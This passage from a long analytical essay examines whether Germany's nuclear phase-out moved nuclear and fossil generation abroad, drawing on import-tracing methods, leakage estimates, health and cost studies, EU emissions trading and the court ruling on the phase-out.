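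The 43.3 TWh still exceed the annual balance of 31.9 TWh because they cover only the hours in which Germany and Luxembourg were short of electricity. In the remaining hours, the two countries had a total surplus of 11.5 TWh. The annual balance subtracts this surplus, even though electricity exported on a sunny June afternoon can't meet demand on a December morning.

### How the methods assign a source

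Each method estimates the energy mix by assigning each hour's imports to countries of origin, then multiplying each country's amount by the shares of nuclear, wind, gas and other sources in its generation during that hour. The result therefore depends mostly on which countries the imports are assigned to.

The methods can give very different results, as a hypothetical hour shows. Denmark generates 3 GW from wind and uses 3 GW. It also imports 3 GW of hydropower from Norway and exports 3 GW to Germany. France exports 9 GW of nuclear electricity to Italy and Spain. Germany has no other imports and exports nothing.

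| Method | Source of Germany's 3 GW |
|---|---|
| Flows at the German border | 3 GW Danish wind |
| Flow tracing with local generation | 1.5 GW Danish wind, 1.5 GW Norwegian hydropower |
| Flow tracing of net exports | 3 GW Norwegian hydropower |
| European pool of border flows | 1.8 GW French nuclear, 0.6 GW Danish wind, 0.6 GW Norwegian hydropower |
| European pool of net exports | 2.25 GW French nuclear, 0.75 GW Norwegian hydropower |

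The simplest method looks only at the last border. The electricity came from Denmark, Denmark generated wind power, and so Germany imported wind power.

Flow tracing follows physical flows through the grid and assumes that electricity mixes at each stop, like water from several pipes in a tank. In one version, which Schäfer and colleagues call direct coupling, whatever enters Denmark mixes with everything Danish plants generate. The mixture in this hour is half hydropower and half wind, and Danish and German customers both receive it. In the other version, aggregated coupling, a country's own plants serve its own customers first and only its surplus joins the transit flows. Denmark has no surplus in the example, so all the electricity that reaches Germany is Norwegian.

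The pooling methods combine the exports of all European countries, regardless of location, and assign every importer the same mix. If the pool includes every cross-border flow, Denmark counts as an exporter of 3 GW, alongside Norway with 3 GW and France with 9 GW. If it includes only net exports, Denmark drops out and France supplies three quarters of the pool. Germany then appears to import mainly French nuclear power in an hour when no electricity crossed the French-German border. This seems absurd as a description of physical flows, but it makes some sense in a joint market, where French supply to Italy leaves other electricity free for Germany.

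In the real data for 2024, Denmark supplied up to 18.2 TWh of Germany's imports under methods that emphasise local flows, but only 0.35 TWh when net commercial exports are pooled. The Netherlands' contribution fell from as much as 8.8 TWh to 1.4 TWh. Sweden's share rose from 4 percent of imports when only the last border crossed is counted to as much as 15 percent under methods based on net exports. France was a major source in every calculation, with 14.6 to 20.6 TWh, because it borders Germany and has one of Europe's largest surpluses.

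Nuclear power was among the largest sources by most of the methods, at 14.6 to 21.5 TWh. Hydropower supplied 12.1 to 16.6 TWh, and wind and solar together 7.5 to 22.2 TWh. The amount of nuclear electricity varies less than its share, which can correctly be calculated from either total or net imports. The highest amount is 28 percent of the 77.2 TWh that Germany bought in total, while the lowest is more than a third of net imports.

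Better data would not settle which method is right. The European auction calculates each zone's net position, meaning how much it should buy or sell on balance, and does not match a French seller with a German buyer. Only the net positions have an economic meaning. An algorithm then works out the flows between neighbouring countries for scheduling, and most import statistics use those flows. Trades later in the day do have a buyer and a seller, but the published data show only the links along each route, not where it starts and ends. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that nobody can clearly define the origin of imports in a coupled market. They recommend using net positions for economic analysis and stating the method clearly wherever someone needs an origin anyway.

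The figures still have some use, but this argument means that a figure for imported nuclear electricity describes a way of dividing up European generation. All the methods also use each exporting country's average mix, which may not match the plants that increased their output, as in the busy hour of the two-country example.

### Nuclear imports compared with German reactors

SMARD puts nuclear power's share of Germany's electricity imports in 2025 at 22.0 percent, or about 14.3 TWh. But the import total published beside these figures is 76.2 TWh, and 22.0 percent of that would be 16.8 TWh. The regulator evidently calculated the share from a smaller total of about 65 TWh (14.3 divided by 0.22). Schäfer and colleagues explain that SMARD gets this smaller total by netting purchases and sales at each border hour by hour. The same method gave 66.9 TWh for 2024, so 65 TWh is about what one would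 expect for 2025.

Dividing the 14.3 TWh by the net imports of 21.9 TWh does not give the nuclear share of Germany's net imports, even though the result is about two thirds, because the 14.3 TWh leaves out most exports while the net figure subtracts all of them.

The regulator put the nuclear share of Germany's imports in 2024 at 27.5 percent, or about 18.4 of 66.9 TWh. This is near the middle of the range that Schäfer and colleagues found. Nuclear imports fell by roughly 4 TWh in 2025, which fits the change in trading partners. Imports from France fell by 14.3 percent to 13.7 TWh, while those from the Netherlands, which has only one small reactor, rose by 48.1 percent to 13.1 TWh. Nuclear imports have probably fallen further, because in the third quarter of 2026 Germany bought 37.4 percent less from France than a year earlier.

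Germany's nuclear imports in 2025 were about a tenth of the roughly 140 TWh its reactors generated in 2010, and about two fifths of what its last three reactors produced in 2022. These imports covered 3.1 percent of the 465.9 TWh drawn from the German grid. They covered 2.8 percent of gross consumption, which also includes the power stations' own use and industrial networks and was 517.2 TWh according to BDEW. Even the method with the highest result gives only 21.5 TWh for 2024, equal to 15 percent of German nuclear output in 2010 and less than 5 percent of grid consumption in 2024.

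Even these percentages may overstate how much foreign nuclear power Germans use, because subtracting exports from imports separately at each border still counts electricity that enters from France and moves on to Austria or Poland in the same hour. Not all of these imports are new, since Germany already bought electricity from France and the Czech Republic when it had 17 reactors of its own. Nuclear imports have therefore replaced less than half of the nuclear electricity that Germany once generated.

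### The fossil share

Fossil fuels probably account for somewhat less of Germany's imported electricity than nuclear power does. A rough estimate for 2025 comes from multiplying each neighbour's deliveries to Germany by the approximate share of its electricity generated from coal, gas and oil.

| Supplier | Deliveries to Germany (TWh) | Approximate fossil share | Fossil electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
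| Netherlands | 13.1 | 45% | 5.9 |
| Denmark | 19.4 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Poland | 2.5 | 70% | 1.8 |
| Belgium | 6.2 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 | 40% | 1.1 |
| France, Norway, Switzerland, Sweden and Austria | 32.5 | 3% | 1.0 |

The sum is about 13 TWh, or 17 percent of gross imports. The same crude method gives about 21 percent for nuclear power, close to the regulator's 22.0 percent, so the 17 percent figure is unlikely to be far off. It could be a little low, because the method uses annual averages and Germany buys a lot of electricity in the evening, when its neighbours' solar plants have also stopped and their gas plants generate more.

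The fossil share of imports, like the nuclear share, depends on whether exports are subtracted. Schäfer and colleagues give ranges for nuclear, hydropower, wind and solar in 2024, and the remainder came from fossil fuels, biomass and waste combined. Without subtracting exports, Germany imported 77.2 TWh, and the highest values for the four sources leave a remainder of at least 17 TWh, or 22 percent. Net physical imports were 40.8 TWh, and the lowest values leave at most 7 TWh, or 16 percent. Net imports come largely from France and the Nordic countries, which burn little coal or gas, while the Netherlands contributes almost nothing to them.

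Germany still generates most of the fossil electricity it uses. Its coal and gas plants fed 156 TWh into the grid in 2025, about twelve times its estimated imports of fossil electricity.

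## Whether the closures raised generation abroad

A reactor closure can raise generation abroad even if Germany remains a net exporter of electricity. If Germany would have sold its neighbours 30 TWh on balance and sells 20 TWh instead, they have to generate the missing 10 TWh themselves or use less. Germany exported more electricity than it imported in every year from 2011 to 2017, while ten of its reactors closed. That surplus doesn't prove that other countries had no gap to fill, though people who defend the phase-out often say it does.

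Import figures can also greatly overstate leakage. Innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2024) compares the twelve months before the last three reactors closed with the twelve months after. Germany went from net exports of about 21.3 TWh to net imports of about 22.9 TWh, a swing of 44.2 TWh. The reactors had generated only 29.5 TWh in their last year, according to the trade journal Prozesswärme (2024). Dividing the swing by the lost output gives a leakage rate of 150 percent. But the closures gave foreign plants no reason to generate more than Germany had lost, so at least a third of the swing must have had other causes, such as low consumption in France and the return of French reactors after the outages of 2022.

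The same division gives a more believable but no more reliable result for 2011. *Impacts of Germany's nuclear phase-out on electricity imports and exports* (Loreck, Hermann and colleagues, 2013), a report that the Öko-Institut wrote for Greenpeace Germany, says that nuclear output fell by 32.6 TWh from 2010 to 2011 and the export surplus fell by 11.4 TWh. That would be a leakage rate of 35 percent. But some of the fall in the surplus came from the weather, because Scandinavia bought German electricity in 2010, when it had little rain, and sold hydropower to Germany in 2011, when it had a lot. German renewable output also grew by 20.2 TWh and consumption fell by 8.3 TWh, which would have pushed exports up if the reactors had kept running. The weather makes 35 percent too high, while the other two changes make it too low, and the trade balance alone isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

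| Periods compared | Change in net trade | Nuclear loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March to 25 May, 2010 and 2011 | 3.2 GW | 5.2 GW | 62% |
| 2010 and 2011 | 11.4 TWh | 32.6 TWh | 35% |
| Years before and after 15 April 2023 | 44.2 TWh | 29.5 TWh | 150% |

The spring figures are from Berghmans, who concluded that Germany had offset two thirds of its lost output through trade. Several other German reactors were down in those weeks for inspections planned long before the ban.

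### A counterfactual for 2011 to 2017

Jarvis and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the closures from everything else that changed. They first compared the twelve months before 15 March 2011 with the twelve months after, matching hours with similar demand. Per hour, nuclear plants produced about 5 GWh less after that date, hard coal plants 2 to 3 GWh more, and gas plants about 2 GWh more.

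This comparison works only close to the date of a sudden closure. The owners knew years ahead about the 2015 and 2017 closures and could prepare for them. Coal also became much cheaper relative to gas between 2011 and 2015, so coal plants would have run more even if no reactor had closed.

For the full period, Jarvis and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly observations of individual power plants. Its inputs included electricity demand, the weather, each plant's type and running cost, and the amount of capacity with lower running costs available in that hour. Hourly output data for individual plants exist only from 2015 on, but the inputs go back to 2010, so the model could also estimate each plant's output in the earlier years.

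The model treated each border connection as another power plant. If France sent 100 MWh to Germany in an hour, the French border "produced" 100 MWh, and if Germany sent 100 MWh to France, it produced minus 100 MWh. The model could then estimate how trade responded to a shortage in the same way it estimated how a coal plant in the Ruhr responded.

Then they ran the model twice. The first run used the actual demand left after nuclear and renewable output. In the second, the closed reactors stayed open and ran at 80 percent of capacity on average, with less in summer, when operators usually schedule maintenance. This left less demand for coal plants, gas plants and imports to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the closures. The table gives annual averages from March 2011 to the end of 2017, in TWh.

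| Source | With the closures | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.3 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |

Germany is a net exporter in both runs, but the closures cut its surplus from 27.4 to 17.2 TWh. If foreign plants made up the whole difference, the leakage rate for electricity is

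10.2 ÷ 53.2 = 0.19, or about 19 percent.

The other four fifths were domestic substitution, and hard coal alone replaced more than half of the lost nuclear output.

The true rate may have been a little lower. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures did not change electricity prices in neighbouring countries, but in a coupled market the closures almost certainly raised those prices. They point out that their estimate of what the imports cost is therefore probably too low. Their estimate of the quantity imported should be too high, because German buyers import less when foreign electricity is more expensive. Customers abroad may also have used slightly less electricity when prices rose, in which case foreign plants did not have to replace all the electricity that Germany stopped exporting.

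The main calculation also holds German wind and solar output fixed. But after Fukushima the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent, so some wind and solar plants may have been built because of the phase-out. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for up to 30 TWh a year of extra output from such plants, their estimate of the increase in fossil generation fell by about 5 TWh. The estimated increase in net imports would presumably fall too.

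On data not used to train it, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in their annual averages. It is therefore good enough for estimating yearly totals but rather poor for estimating one plant's output in a given hour. The method gives no standard errors, so the 19 percent figure has no margin of error and is best read as about a fifth.

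The answer also depends on the counterfactual. In this one, all ten reactors keep running until the end of 2017, which fits the 2010 law. Berghmans estimates that under that law, no reactor still working in 2010 would have closed before January 2019. Under the 2002 law, several of the oldest would have used up their allowances during these years. Compared with the 2002 law, the ban removed less electricity, so fewer terawatt hours of generation moved abroad, even if the rate was the same.

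Forecasts from 2011 had predicted similar results. *German Nuclear Policy Reconsidered* (Fürsch, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2011) used a model of the European electricity markets to compare an early phase-out with longer reactor lifetimes. In the modelled early phase-out, old coal plants that stayed open longer and new gas plants replaced most of the lost nuclear capacity, while imports rose and exports fell. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* (Kunz and Weigt) later checked several such forecasts against events from 2011 to 2013 and found that the modellers had correctly expected a smaller export surplus and only a modest effect on prices.

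### Deaths and costs in Germany

Replacing nuclear power with other generation inside Germany did considerable harm. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from German power plants by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles from the same plants caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, roughly 80 percent of them due to hard coal.

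Their 2019 paper put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year:

| Item | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs, including trade | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower nuclear accident and waste costs | −0.2 |

(The items do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Most of the total depends on how many deaths the extra pollution causes and on the value of a statistical life, which economists use to put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. The paper used $7.9 million per life.

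In the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues gave a much lower range of €3 to €8 billion a year. Currency explains only a little of the change, since $12.2 billion was worth about €10.8 billion in 2017. The valuation of deaths probably explains much of the rest. The 2019 paper already contained two alternatives within the later range. One used a value of $3 million per life, which the OECD's estimate for Germany suggests, and the total was $6.4 billion, or about €5.7 billion. The other used readings from air pollution monitors near the power plants instead of reported emissions. It gave 493 deaths a year, which brings the total to about $8.2 billion, or €7.3 billion. The main finding on what replaced the reactors was the same in both versions.

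Both versions conclude that the costs exceeded the benefits. In 2019 Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be for the policy to break even. A cost of $12 billion a year over 21 years comes to about $250 billion. The highest estimates for Fukushima are around $750 billion, so the chance of one such accident in Germany over that period would have to be about one in three. Using the published version's cost range, it would have to be roughly 10 to 25 percent. Jarvis and colleagues cite research estimating a 50 percent chance of another Fukushima-sized accident every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4 percent of them, so its risk over 21 years was about 1 percent at most.

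This calculation measures a catastrophe by its expected cost in money. Someone who gives extra weight to very large disasters will accept a lower break-even probability, though Jarvis and colleagues think their risk aversion would have to be extreme.

### Whether foreign reactors produced more

A 19 percent leakage rate for electricity does not mean that 19 percent of Germany's nuclear generation moved abroad. Loreck and colleagues argued that none of it did, and they thought it possible to rule out that the closures had increased output from French reactors.

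Their reasoning matches the busy hour of the two-country example. Foreign reactors already run as much as they can, so when a German reactor closes and the price rises, the foreign owners earn more but can't generate more electricity.

They add that France exports most in summer, when its own demand is low, and that German closures do not affect the size of this surplus. Trade figures give this some support. In 2010 Germany sold France 6.7 TWh more than it bought. In 2011 it bought 2.4 TWh more than it sold, but from January to November 2012, with the eight reactors still closed, it sold 8.1 TWh more than it bought. This reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because Germany might have sold more in 2012 with those reactors open.

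Kunz et al. (2011) reached the same conclusion with ELMOD, a model of the European power market and grid. In their simulation, closing seven reactors raised Germany's net imports, especially from the Netherlands, Austria and Poland, but none of the increase came from nuclear plants because these were already in full use. However, they simulated a winter day, when French reactors are least likely to have spare capacity because French homes rely heavily on electric heating.

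On a mild weekend night, French demand can fall below what the reactors are able to produce. EDF, which runs them, then turns some of them down, and many can reduce their output by more than half within an hour or so. A buyer in Germany can prevent such a reduction, as in the quiet hour of the two-country example. Loreck and colleagues' claim to have ruled this out is too strong. They come close to saying it happens when they write that France sells surplus nuclear power abroad only if it would otherwise have to cut output.

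The German closures probably did not raise French nuclear output often. They could do so only in hours when a French reactor was running below capacity for lack of demand and the lines to Germany still had room. The lines had room in the 70 percent of hours in 2011 when, according to Loreck and colleagues, the two countries had the same price. But at an ordinary daytime price of €40 to €60, the plant that would meet extra demand is almost certainly a fossil one. In the small hours of summer 2011, French prices were around €20 lower than German ones and not far above the running cost of a reactor. French reactors may well have had spare capacity then, but so large a price gap shows that the lines were usually full, so the reactors could not have sent more power to Germany. Any extra nuclear generation would have to have come from hours when both countries had low prices, or from nights when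 the closures themselves helped to fill the lines.

Berghmans estimated how much of the additional electricity Germany bought from France in the spring of 2011 could have been nuclear. He compared the purchases, hour by hour, with the output of French coal, gas and oil plants, and concluded that at most about 20 percent could count as nuclear. The comparison does not show what French plants would have done without those purchases. It also covers ten weeks of spring, when French reactors had more spare capacity than in winter.

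These numbers give a rough range for nuclear leakage. If a fifth of the 10.2 TWh was nuclear, foreign reactors produced about 2 TWh a year more because of the closures:

2.0 ÷ 53.2 = 0.04, or about 4 percent.

If Loreck and colleagues are right, the rate is zero. Even if every additional kilowatt hour from abroad had been nuclear, the rate could not have exceeded 19 percent, which is the rate for all electricity. Schäfer and colleagues' nuclear figures for 2024 do not change this, because tracing assigns electricity to a source but does not show whether the reactors would have produced it anyway.

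Even the 4 percent may count some electricity twice. A reactor holds a limited amount of fuel between refuelling stops. If EDF saves fuel on a night with low demand, it can often use that fuel later, so an extra sale in May may mean slightly less output the following winter.

French output depends much more on the condition of the reactors than on foreign demand. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) finds that France exports electricity when many reactors are available, and needs imports and gas plants when few are. Since 2011 the growth of solar power has led EDF to turn its reactors down more often, particularly around midday in spring and summer. This leaves more spare capacity, but Germany usually has surplus solar power in the same hours and doesn't need to import more electricity.

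Over a longer period, German demand could also affect, by raising prices, whether owners abroad keep reactors open or build new ones. Jarvis and colleagues found that the closures raised the German wholesale price by $1.80 per MWh on average. If prices abroad had risen by the same amount, a 1 GW reactor producing about 7.4 TWh a year would have earned $13 million more annually. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly €500 million for extending the life of one German reactor, so ten years of the extra income would cover about a quarter of that. This could change a close decision, but it would not be enough to save a reactor that was losing a lot of money.

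Building new reactors takes even longer. A European reactor usually takes well over a decade from the decision to the first electricity, so a project started because of the 2011 closures would hardly show up in data that end in 2017. France announced six new reactors in 2022, and Belgium agreed to keep two old ones open for another ten years. Both governments mainly cited climate policy and the security of their own supply. They may also have expected Germany to be a reliable customer, but no study of hourly data can show how much that mattered.

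Germany's decision could also have reduced nuclear power elsewhere by persuading other countries to follow. Switzerland and Italy dropped plans for new reactors in 2011, but they were also reacting to Fukushima. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the German exit notes that many countries now plan to expand nuclear power, which suggests that few have followed Germany.

### The closures of 2021 to 2023

The rate for 2011 to 2017 may not apply to the last closures, because by then Germany had less coal capacity to fall back on and a larger joint market to buy from. The best evidence on these closures comes from the government's decision to postpone them by three and a half months. *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2024), by Dimitrios Glynos and Hendrik Scharf of TU Dresden, uses ELMOD and a second market model, ELTRAMOD, to compare the postponement with a counterfactual in which Germany had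 no nuclear plants from the start of 2023.

The postponement reduced gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 TWh, of which 1.6 TWh was in Germany. It also lowered the average German electricity price by almost €9 per MWh and German carbon dioxide emissions by 3.3 million tonnes. If the reactors had closed on time, gas plants outside Germany would have produced 1.3 TWh more. The three reactors generated about 6.7 TWh in 2023 before they closed, so the leakage rate is 19 percent when only foreign gas plants are counted.

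The rate for all electricity must have been higher, because foreign coal plants would also have produced more. We can estimate it roughly from the German emissions. Gas plants emit about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so 1.6 TWh less gas power saves about 0.7 million tonnes. The other 2.6 million tonnes of savings must have come mostly from coal plants, which emit 0.9 to 1.2 tonnes per MWh, so they correspond to 2.2 to 2.9 TWh of coal power. That leaves another 2.2 to 2.9 TWh of the 6.7 TWh for plants abroad, a leakage rate of about 33 to 43 percent. Glynos and Scharf do not give this figure, and it ignores storage and any wind power that operators had to switch off because the grid was congested.

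If about 33 to 43 percent of the 29.5 TWh of lost nuclear output moved abroad, the closures explain some 10 to 13 TWh of the 44.2 TWh swing after April 2023, or less than a third. Early 2023 was unusual because of the energy crisis, so the share for the following year could well be different.

Other accounts of these closures compare only the periods before and after. Fraunhofer ISE's *One Year Since Germany's Nuclear Exit* (2024) reports that renewable generation replaced the nuclear output, while savings, rooftop solar power and imports made up for a fall in fossil generation. Clean Energy Wire adds that Germany used less coal than at any time in 60 years. These facts contradict the claim that Germany returned to coal in 2023, but they don't rule out an effect on coal use, because coal and gas plants would probably have produced even less with three reactors still running.

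The effect of closing the three reactors at the end of 2021 is harder to assess, because the energy crisis began soon afterwards and gas prices, French outages and a drought were all changing trade at once. Glynos and Scharf also modelled Germany with more nuclear capacity and in other weather years, and these runs come closest to a test of the closures' effect. They concluded that a few large plants are of limited help against grid bottlenecks in many different regions.

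Estimates for the whole phase-out mostly concern its effects inside Germany. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) found that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of emissions and 5,800 deaths without the phase-out, and estimated that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 percent of its electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9 percent. The annual results of Jarvis and colleagues would add up to almost 250 million tonnes by the end of 2017 alone, so the two studies must differ in the period they cover or in their assumptions. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts the lost nuclear output at 1,100 TWh from 2011 to March 2026 and asks how much fossil generation replaced it. WePlanet assumes that every reactor would have stayed open throughout, so its figure is larger than the loss measured against the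 2010 law, which would have closed some of them by now.

### Emissions under the European cap

The leakage formula does not fit emissions as it does electricity, because the German ban raised emissions at home instead of reducing them. Jarvis and colleagues did not estimate how many tonnes the closures added abroad, but their trade figure implies a rough range. Berghmans assumed emissions of 0.4 tonnes per MWh for modern gas plants and 0.8 for modern coal plants. If such plants supplied the 10.2 TWh, they emitted about 4 to 8 million tonnes a year, compared with the additional 36.3 million tonnes in Germany. Older plants would have emitted more, and any nuclear or hydropower among the sources would lower the figure.

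These are emissions from individual plants. Total European emissions may have risen by less because of the EU Emissions Trading System, which has covered power plants and heavy industry since 2005. The EU issues a limited number of allowances, and a plant's owner must hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide the plant emits. If a German coal plant emits an extra tonne because a reactor has closed, its owner has to buy an allowance that somebody else would have used. This raises the price slightly, and a cement works in Spain or a power plant in Poland emits a tonne less. As long as the number of allowances stays fixed and companies eventually use them all, the closures change where and when emissions occur but not their total.

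The system also limits carbon leakage, in which generation moves to places with a lower carbon price. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (Schlott, Bilousova and colleagues, 2021) models a Europe in which richer regions charge more for carbon than poorer ones and coal remains a major source of power in the east and south-east. Power plants in Germany and its EU neighbours pay the same allowance price, so a German power company can't avoid it by buying from a coal plant in Poland or the Czech Republic.

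Carbon prices moved in line with this account, at least at first. When Germany shut down its seven oldest reactors in March 2011, the price of an allowance jumped by €1.29, according to Berghmans. He expected the phase-out to add between 324 and 468 million tonnes to German emissions by 2020. In a survey he cites, analysts forecast an allowance price of €43 in 2020 with an early phase-out and €35 without one.

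The allowance price then fell and stayed below €10 for most of the next six years. The recession had left companies with far more allowances than they needed. In those years, an additional tonne of CO2 from a German coal plant hardly forced anyone else to emit less at the time. The plant used an allowance that would otherwise have been saved for later, so under a fixed cap the reduction elsewhere would only have been postponed.

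But the cap did not stay fixed. In 2019 the EU began moving part of the surplus allowances into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled those in the reserve above a certain limit. For the first five years, it moved 24 percent of the surplus each year, as long as the surplus was large. At that rate, about three quarters of any allowances left unused throughout would have gone into the reserve (1 − 0.76⁵ = 0.75), and the EU would most likely have cancelled them. Allowances that German coal plants used in 2014 could not be cancelled. If nobody reacted to the small price increase at the time, later cuts elsewhere therefore offset only about a quarter of the additional emissions from those years. This calculation is simplified, but economists generally agree that the reserve weakened the cap's offsetting effect.

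The cap mainly affects the 2019 paper's estimate of $1.8 billion in climate damage, which would shrink if other companies reduced their emissions in response. It has much less effect on the deaths, because the system does not cover soot or sulphur dioxide. When a Spanish cement works burns less coal, the air gets cleaner in Spain, but people living near a German coal plant still breathe the additional pollution.

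## Whether the imports defeat Germany's reasons for closing its reactors

The fourth step of the argument is that the harm a ban targets arises wherever production or use takes place. For nuclear power, whether this is true depends on which harm people had in mind. A meltdown contaminates the area around the plant no matter who bought the electricity, so imports can't bring back the risk from a closed reactor. But someone who thinks it wrong to use nuclear power at all would also object to buying it from France. The best evidence of why Germany closed its reactors is the advice the government received in 2011 and the constitutional court's later account of the law's purpose.

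### What the government's advisers wanted

In spring 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel gave seventeen people eight weeks to advise her on nuclear power. They included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the head of the chemical company BASF, a trade union leader and several professors. One member, the political scientist Miranda Schreurs (2014), recalls in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* that neither the nuclear industry nor the environmental groups were represented. In *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the group, called the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, advised withdrawing from nuclear power within a decade "to rule out future risks that arise from nuclear in Germany".

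The members thought Fukushima had changed how people saw the danger of reactors, though they did not think reactors had become more dangerous. Perceptions changed because the accident happened in a high-tech country, no one could say for weeks how bad the damage would be, and the cause was a wave that the plant's designers had not planned for. Schreurs adds that safety standards are limited by what the people who write them can imagine. German plants had to withstand a plane crash, for example, but the designers had not pictured aircraft as large as today's.

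The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Some rejected nuclear power categorically because they thought the damage from the worst accidents had no clear limit in space or time, so nobody could properly weigh it against the benefits. Others wanted to compare nuclear power with coal, wind and other sources, counting both the likelihood and the size of the harm. The two groups could still agree on what to do, because both believed that Germany had less risky ways to make electricity. They also agreed that a rational person need not simply multiply damage by probability, the method Jarvis and colleagues later used to calculate that the phase-out's costs exceeded its benefits.

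The Ethics Commission also anticipated the objection about imports. It said Germany could not simply replace the lost output with additional power from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries, which would contradict "the basic principle of a responsible withdrawal". It expected Germany to manage without having to import nuclear power. It did not oppose electricity trade as such, and thought Germany would be unwise to aim for complete self-sufficiency. It considered imports a problem only if they worked against the country's own plans for changing its energy supply.

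How well Germany has met these standards depends on what "additional" means. If it means extra nuclear generation, Germany has largely complied, since foreign reactors probably replaced between 0 and 4 percent of the output lost from 2011 to 2017. If it means purchases, importing roughly 14 TWh of nuclear electricity in 2025 looks more like a failure, though a small one. Germany did not strictly have to buy all of it, because its own coal and gas plants could have produced much of it at a higher price.

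Fossil fuels were on the same list, for climate reasons. Yet coal plants replaced much of the lost output, and their pollution killed people. The advisers had said reactors should run only until something less risky could replace them, and it is hard to argue that old coal plants were less risky. By the advisers' own standards, replacing reactors with coal was a much bigger failure than importing electricity.

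### What the constitutional court said about foreign reactors

When power companies sued over the 2011 act, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that parliament wanted to end the use of nuclear energy as early as possible to minimise the residual risk, the risk that remains even when a plant meets every safety requirement. This aim served the state's duties to protect life and health and to preserve the natural foundations of life for future generations.

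Parliament could close German reactors early without new evidence that they were unsafe. The companies called it contradictory to extend the reactors' lives in 2010 and shorten them a few months later with no new findings about the danger. The court replied that allowing a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision. When an accident is very unlikely but could do enormous damage, a legislature may give weight to whether people are willing to accept the risk, and an event abroad can change their willingness.

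The court also held that nuclear plants just across the border did not make the closures pointless. Under German constitutional law, a measure that restricts property must be suitable for its purpose, and suitability depends primarily on what the measure achieves within Germany. Shorter operating lives reduced the risk at home, even though Germany remained exposed to the foreign plants.

The ruling answers only part of the import argument. The test of suitability is easy to meet, since a law passes if it might help to achieve its aim. The court was also considering reactors that would have stood near the border anyway, and in this passage it did not ask whether German demand might keep them running. The ruling means that a national ban can make sense even if neighbouring countries don't adopt one, but how much safer the ban makes Germans is an empirical question.

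### Accidents and waste inside Germany

The companies lost generation rights of more than 1,804 TWh that the 2010 law had given them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called the result a very considerable reduction in risk. Importing electricity from France or elsewhere does not undo that reduction, because it does not restart German reactors such as Isar 2.

The closures reduced Germany's nuclear hazards but did not remove them all. A closed plant cannot have a meltdown at full power, and the danger from its fuel falls as the fuel cools and decays. But spent fuel needs several years of cooling in water before workers can move it to dry storage, and dismantling a plant takes a decade or more. Research reactors and the two fuel factories also still operate.

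The leakage rate for nuclear output probably overstates how much accident risk moved abroad, because the risk of a meltdown depends mainly on how many reactors are running and for how many years, and much less on how much electricity they produce. If a French reactor runs at full power on a night when its operator would otherwise have turned it down, it sells more electricity, but its core would have been hot and full of radioactive material anyway. German demand adds much more risk if it leads an owner to keep a reactor open for ten more years or to build a new one, but the closures probably raised owners' income too little for that to happen often.

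Waste follows output more closely. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 8 TWh and very roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At that rate, the lost 1,804 TWh would have left about 4,500 tonnes:

1,804 ÷ 8 × 20 ≈ 4,500 tonnes.

From 2011 to 2017, the closures avoided about 130 tonnes of spent fuel a year in Germany. If foreign reactors produced 2 TWh a year more as a result, the upper end of the estimate for those years, they added about 5 tonnes a year.

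Germany still has to find a site for the roughly 10,000 tonnes of spent fuel it already had, not counting what it sent for reprocessing. The Ethics Commission thought that a fixed closing date would make it easier to agree on a site, presumably because people would no longer suspect that accepting a repository meant accepting more reactors. Parliament did pass a law for a new nationwide search in 2013, but there is still no site. Imports do not add to Germany's waste problem, because the waste from French electricity stays in France, though that may be unfair to the French.

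Another reason was concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. The Ethics Commission believed that more reactors and more fissile material gave criminals and terrorists more chances, and that only closing the sources would fully solve the problem. Imports do little to weaken this reason, because France already has nuclear weapons and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material throughout the EU. The enrichment plant at Gronau weakens it more, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be modified to make material for bombs.

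### Fallout from plants near the border

The case is weaker for radiation that blows in from abroad. Several foreign plants are close enough that an accident could contaminate German land. The table gives their approximate distances from the border.

| Plant | Country | Distance from Germany | Reactors running in early 2011 | Reactors left at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibstadt | Switzerland | under 1 km | 1 | 1 |
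| Fessenheim | France | 1 km | 2 | 0 |
| Beznau | Switzerland | 6 km | 2 | 2 |
| Cattenom | France | 10 km | 4 | 4 |
| Tihange | Belgium | 60 km | 3 | 1 |
| Temelín | Czech Republic | 60 km | 2 | 2 |
| Doel | Belgium | 120 km | 4 | 1 |

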